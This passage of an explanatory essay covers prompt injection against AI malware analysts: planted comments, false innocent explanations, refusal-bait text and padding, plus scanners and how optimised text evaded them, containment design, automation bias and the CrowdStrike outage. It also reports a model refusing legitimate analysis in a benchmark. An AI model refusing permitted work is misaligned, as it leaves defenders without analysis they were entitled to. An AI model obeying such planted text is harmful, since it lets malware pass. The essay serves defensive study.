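An AI analyst has to read text that the malware's author wrote, such as script comments, function names and messages stored in the file. The author can therefore attempt prompt injection, much as the claimant did with the hidden sentence in the letter about the burst pipe. The added text has no effect when the program runs, so the author loses almost nothing by including it.

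*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 such samples, from four malware families, that Cisco's research group Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The first family, FRUITSHELL, is a simple script with a two-line comment that falsely describes it to AI systems as innocent. Over the following 15 months, at least four other actors copied the comment word for word into nine unrelated scripts. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

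Cruder attempts often fail. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an apparently experimental program that contains a direct order to AI models. The order did not work on some of the models tested. Check Point's *AI Evasion* nevertheless treats the program as the start of a new category of threat.

Other attackers try to stop the analysis rather than change its verdict. ESET's *GuardBreaker* reports that a Russia-aligned group put a request for help with a nuclear weapon into a script used against a target in Ukraine. The group apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and never reach the malicious code. ESET does not report whether this worked. Another attacker filled a file with tens of thousands of repetitions of one phrase to try to push the malicious part beyond what a model could read. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage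 AI Analysis* (2026) describes the refusal trick as practical against naive systems that rely first on a language model. The trick does not stop detection by signatures and behavioural rules, which have no refusal mechanism.

A refusal helps the attacker most if the company's software treats an unfinished analysis as a clean result. If the file stays blocked until a person has checked it, the attacker gains only a delay. Bianco (*Sorry, I can’t help with that*, 2026) warns that even a delay may give an intruder time to finish, and argues that security teams should set their own limits for their AI systems. GPT-6 Astra's refusals in SRE-Bench support Bianco's complaint, since the model refused legitimate analysis without anyone trying to trigger a refusal.

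The most effective text in these studies, from *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), was a false but coherent explanation of why a program had its suspicious abilities. Without the explanation, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly called 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs malicious. With it, the model called 30 of those 35 benign, whereas direct orders changed none of the verdicts to benign. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were less affected, but they often rated the programs as less severe or were less confident. The explanation works as false evidence rather than as an instruction, like the invented research in the test of medical advice.

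### Finding the text or limiting its influence

Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it has to be readable. A scanner can extract readable text, but it must also recognise which text is an attack.

In May 2026, Crawford and McClure, in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, planted text in 20 small programs to make an AI analyst describe a completely different program, then tested two kinds of scanner to detect it. One scanner searched for a fixed pattern, the markers that chat software uses to separate turns in a conversation. When the form of the markers changed slightly, this scanner found none of the 20 attacks, but 8 still fooled one model and 10 fooled a larger one.

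The other scanner was a trained classifier. It flagged all 20 programs in both versions when it read a list of each program's text, but only 15 of 24 functions when it read the original versions' decompiled code. The researchers then used a search program to optimise the planted text against both the classifier and the analyst. For all 20 programs, the search found text that fooled the analyst and that the classifier did not flag when it read the text list. When the classifier read the decompiled code instead, the search succeeded for 13.

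The search used probabilities from inside both models, which a criminal attacking a commercial service would rarely have. The programs were also beginners' exercises, so the classifier may not do as well on real software, which contains a far greater variety of harmless text.

Another approach assumes that some planted text will reach the model and limits its effect. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this on 20 other programs with two models, for a total of 40 cases. Planted text led the models to propose an unsafe action in 35 cases. This fell to 15 when the system presented everything from the file strictly as data. A separate program checked every action against the human analyst's permissions. It blocked all 15 unsafe actions and allowed all 40 legitimate requests.

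*MARS* also labelled text from files as untrusted, and the effect varied by model. When Choi added instruction-like text to the evidence and had the models list claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped flagging 28 of the 44 malicious programs it had previously caught, while GLM-5.2 still flagged all 64 it had caught.

Santos-Grueiro's system also checks the evidence behind each claim, because permission checks cannot stop a false statement from entering the report. Suppose a program contains a sentence about stealing passwords. One tool lists the sentence, the decompiler shows it inside a function, and a third tool repeats it in a summary. A system that counts these as three pieces of evidence may accept that the program steals passwords, although all three come from one sentence that the program's author typed. Santos-Grueiro's system accepted 23 of 40 false claims when it counted such evidence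 separately, and none when it grouped evidence by origin. With grouping, it still kept all 40 claims that had proper support.

The same principle could help against a false innocent explanation. A program's description of itself shows only what its author wrote, so a claim to be a well-known security product needs outside support, such as the vendor's certificate. Asking the model to verify such claims is not enough. In *ALIBI*, doing so roughly halved the number of benign verdicts, but the model still judged 15 of the 35 malicious programs benign.

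### A way past the analyst, or evidence against the file

These results support the view that AI analysts are too easily misled to give verdicts alone. The opposing view is that planted text helps the defender, because honest programmers have little reason to tell a malware analyst that their program is harmless. Talos searches for such text as a sign of malware.

Whether planting text pays depends on how good the analyst is. Let D be the analyst's detection rate without planted text, t the share of those detections that the text prevents, and s the chance that a separate scanner spots the text and blocks the file. Without the text, the malware escapes with probability 1 − D. With it, the probability is

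(1 − s) × (1 − D(1 − t))

if the scanner and the analyst make independent mistakes. Take t as 0.35, from Talos's best techniques. Against an analyst that catches 26% of malware, as Ire did on the hard files, planting text pays only if the scanner spots it less than 11% of the time. The malware would probably have escaped anyway, and the text adds a new way to get caught. Against an analyst that catches 83%, planting pays unless the scanner spots the text at least 63% of the time. The figures come from different systems and only illustrate the relationship, but they suggest that better analysts will give malware authors more reason to try.

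Planted text is the strongest evidence of malice when it gives the model orders or makes requests meant to provoke a refusal. Even such text doesn't prove malice, because harmless programs with AI features also contain instructions for models, and security researchers write test files that include such text. If a company blocked every file with such text, a saboteur could get a harmless program blocked by adding a comment to its code.

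The argument is much weaker for false explanations. Genuine security products also describe themselves and share many abilities with malware, so a false explanation looks suspicious only to someone who already knows it is untrue. In the *ALIBI* test, such text prevented 30 of 35 detections. If t is 30/35 and the analyst otherwise catches 83% of malware, a scanner would have to spot 81% of false explanations to remove the attacker's advantage from using them. Neither of Crawford and McClure's scanners was built to look for them.

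An AI analyst's "benign" verdict therefore deserves less trust than a "malicious" verdict that cites particular functions. A malware author wants the "benign" verdict and controls much of the text it is based on, so a company should not release a suspicious file on that verdict alone. The "malicious" verdict is harder for the author to exploit and easier for an expert to check, although Ire's false alarms show that it can still be wrong.

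## Limiting the harm when a model is fooled

If a company keeps a suspicious file blocked until a second check clears it, a wrong verdict from its AI analyst does less harm, though the analyst is no harder to fool. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2020) argues that robustness is most likely to come from such defences in the system around the model.

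Lohn argues that developers should assume attackers will fool some of their models, and design the rest of the system to limit the damage. The main reason is that defences inside the model keep failing. Each tends to work only against a narrow type of attack, and finding a new attack takes less effort than retraining the model. In Lohn's example, a sticker makes a car's software read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. This causes a crash only if the car then drives into a busy junction. The car might still stop because its laser detects crossing traffic, or because other cars are stopping.

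The primer gives no measurements to support its argument, but later results are consistent with it. The best image classifiers still misclassify about a quarter of images under attack, whereas software that prevents outside text from changing an AI agent's plan can block some actions whatever the model does.

### Four ways to contain a mistake

A hidden sentence in a letter could trick the insurer's claims agent into paying a false claim, but the system around the agent can help limit the harm.

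| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | A second test that does not fail for the same reasons as the first | A clerk phones the customer on the number in the file |
| Limited authority | The model can take only actions whose worst result the owner can accept | The agent can pay at most $2,000 per claim and $20,000 a day |
| Reversibility | The owner can undo an action after finding the mistake | The insurer holds each payment for three days |
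| Safe fallback | A way to carry on without the model that does little harm | Clerks process claims by hand |

The daily limit matters because an attacker can repeat a successful trick. With only a limit per claim, 500 letters could cost the insurer $1 million. Suppose the insurer has both limits and the three-day hold, and discovers the fraud at the end of the fifth day. Only the first two days' payments have gone out, so it loses at most $40,000. But the daily limit also lets an attacker delay payments to honest customers by using it up with false claims.

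Some harm is irreversible. The insurer can cancel a payment it is still holding, but it can't recall medical records that the agent has emailed to a stranger. To guard against data theft, it has to rely more on limiting what the agent can read and send.

Attackers can also exploit a fallback. If a mail scanner lets everything through whenever its model fails, an attacker who can crash the model doesn't need to fool it. If the scanner blocks everything instead, the same attacker can stop the company's mail. Extra checks involve a similar trade-off. If a car stops whenever any of its sensors detects a junction, it is hard to trick into running a stop sign, but easier to halt on a motorway with a fake stop sign.

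### Whether two detectors are better than one

Suppose a company scans every file with two detectors, each of which misses 10% of malware. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of malware. If their errors are independent, 1% of malware gets past both, but if every trick that fools the first also fools the second, 10% does.

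Tests of real products suggest that different tools often miss the same malware. In the Oak Ridge laboratory's test of four commercial tools, 37% of the malware got past all four. No tool missed more than 66%, so if their errors had been independent, at most 19% (0.66⁴) would have got past all of them.

Attackers who can test their malware against both detectors before releasing it can increase the overlap in what the detectors miss. Of 1,000 new malicious programs, 100 get past the first detector, and if errors are independent, the second catches 90 of those. An attacker with copies of both products can keep altering those 90 until they get past both detectors. All 100 then get through, the same 10% as in the worst case. The attacker can also rework the other 900, which would push both detectors' miss rates above 10%, so a detection rate measured on existing malware does not limit what such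 an attacker can achieve.

Combining detectors with independent errors still makes the attacker work harder. If each new variant of a program has a 10% chance of passing each detector, the attacker needs 10 variants on average to get past one detector and 100 to get past two. The extra work is a small obstacle if software makes and tests the variants automatically.

A company gains more from a check that an attacker cannot practise on, such as its own list of approved programs, than from one the attacker can. An attacker can test files offline against the part of a commercial security product that runs on the endpoint, but testing them against the maker's servers may reveal the new malware to the maker.

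### What a person needs in order to catch the mistake

Human approval can be an independent check on a model because people and models make different mistakes. It works only if the person has enough time and information that the model lacks, and is willing to disagree.

Time is often the first limit on human review. The detector that checked a million files at a 1% false alarm rate produced about 10,900 alerts. At ten minutes each, one analyst would need about 1,800 hours to review them, or about a year of full-time work. Some decisions also happen too fast for anyone to review. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the computers that run physical equipment such as dams and power plants. In it, nine government agencies warn that when AI directly influences control of this equipment, problems can escalate before operators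 notice them.

The person also needs evidence that hasn't been influenced by the attacker. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary of the burst-pipe letter sees what the hidden sentence caused the agent to write. Reading the original letter would be better, and phoning the customer would be better still. CISA and its partners suggest training operators to check AI output against separate sensors or their own senses.

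The sources a model cites can make its wrong answers more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, however, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong.

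| Physician's view of the cited sources | Cases | Physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the AI's answer | 25 | 23 (92.0%) |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 8 (34.8%) |

These are small numbers, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the answer, so the second row may contain the more plausible errors. Nobody was attacking the system, but an attacker who could plant a document in its library would try to produce this combination of a wrong answer and a source that seems to support it.

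Even people with time and good evidence may not want to overrule a machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after receiving suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

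Training people about AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

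### Analysts who trusted "harmless"

Security analysts show the same bias, mainly towards the verdict that an attacker wants. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Of 167 professional analysts, 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and 52 worked without it. The rest received the emails in the agent's order without knowing why. The agent had made no errors on the chosen emails, so Bono replaced some of its verdicts with false ones, backed by plausible reasons.

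When the agent labeled a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw the label missed the threat, compared with 17% of those working without the agent. When it labeled a harmless email malicious, 54% of those who saw the label made the same mistake, compared with 48% of those working without the agent. This second difference could easily be due to chance.

Suppose an agent misses 10% of malicious emails. If the analyst's errors did not depend on the agent's verdict, 1.7% of malicious emails would get past both (10% × 17%). When the analyst sees the verdict, 4.6% would get past both. The analyst still stops more than half of the emails the agent misses, but is far from an independent check.

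Bono concludes instead that analysts should not look at emails the agent considers harmless. The product already closes those reports automatically. Under that arrangement, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, which is a strong reason for a busy team to adopt it. But if an attacker fools the agent, no person checks the email. A company could have analysts review a random sample of the closed reports without seeing the agent's verdicts. This would reveal a rising miss rate but would not stop most individual attacks.

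Hiding the AI's answer until the person has decided is one of the better-supported remedies. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But in the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and many still gave up a correct one. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which explanations helped when they made the AI's answer easy to verify, but could otherwise make people rely on it more.

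Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. Those who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating of three other language models, scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The traffic light may be less useful against an attack than against ordinary errors, since a text that misleads one model may also mislead the others and turn the light green.

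### The CrowdStrike outage

Every added check is more software that can fail, and security software often has extensive privileges. On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found that 759 of 2,232 US hospitals had network disruptions that coincided with the update. The study measured failing services, not injuries to patients.

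An update that CrowdStrike released as part of its regular operations caused the crash, according to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). No attack or model error was involved. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update contained rules for recognising suspicious behaviour, which are separate from the product's AI models. One new rule examined a 21st input value, but the product supplied only 20, so the program tried to read past the end of its list and crashed. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the mismatch had never caused trouble.

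CrowdStrike had a program that checked updates before release, but it approved this one because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. Two detectors can likewise miss the same file when they share a mistake.

Such an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program. CrowdStrike's product runs partly in the Windows kernel, where a crash brings down the whole computer. The company uses the kernel because it lets the product see activity across the system, block malicious programs and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary software. Less access would have limited the damage but might have weakened protection. Channel Dive reports that Microsoft and security companies are redesigning Windows and security products to make them more resilient without weakening protection.

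CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, in which an update goes to a few computers first and spreads only if they keep working. If this update had first reached 1% of the computers it crashed, 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But staging makes the remaining customers wait longer for protection against a new attack. Staging also matters for learned detectors, because a new model that mistakes an essential system file for malware could disable computers without any programming error. CrowdStrike lists sudden rises in false alarms among the problems that staged releases should limit.

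### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, and requires measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality where appropriate. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

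These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. For AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope.

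The guidance that CISA published with eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries in December 2025 is voluntary, but more specific. For industrial control systems, the agencies recommend that operators:

- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision;
- set thresholds at which the plant goes back to non-AI systems, and keep staff able to run it manually;
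- send data out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent way in;
- log the AI's inputs and outputs so that investigators can trace its decisions.

They also state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

Critics often object that nobody can verify duties like those in Article 15. An inspector can test a model against known attacks, but passing is weak evidence that it will withstand a new one. Lohn describes a defence that works when attackers limit the average change to a picture's pixels but fails when they limit the largest change. CISA and its partners acknowledge that AI decisions can be hard to trace or explain, which complicates audits. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards are written mostly for office and business computing, and they leave open whether tools for explaining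 models are good enough for industrial use.

Much of the system around a model is easier to inspect than the model itself. An inspector can try to make the insurer's agent pay $2,001, or switch off a plant's AI and time how long operators take to regain manual control. The inspector can also check logs to see whether a person approved each decision and how many seconds it took. A company can test whether approvers would disagree with a wrong verdict by occasionally giving them one, as Bono did, provided this causes no harm. These tests can show how much damage a fooled model could do, even if the inspector doesn't know how an attacker would fool it. They don't establish that the model meets Article 15's standard of robustness, and their results hold only until somebody changes the settings.
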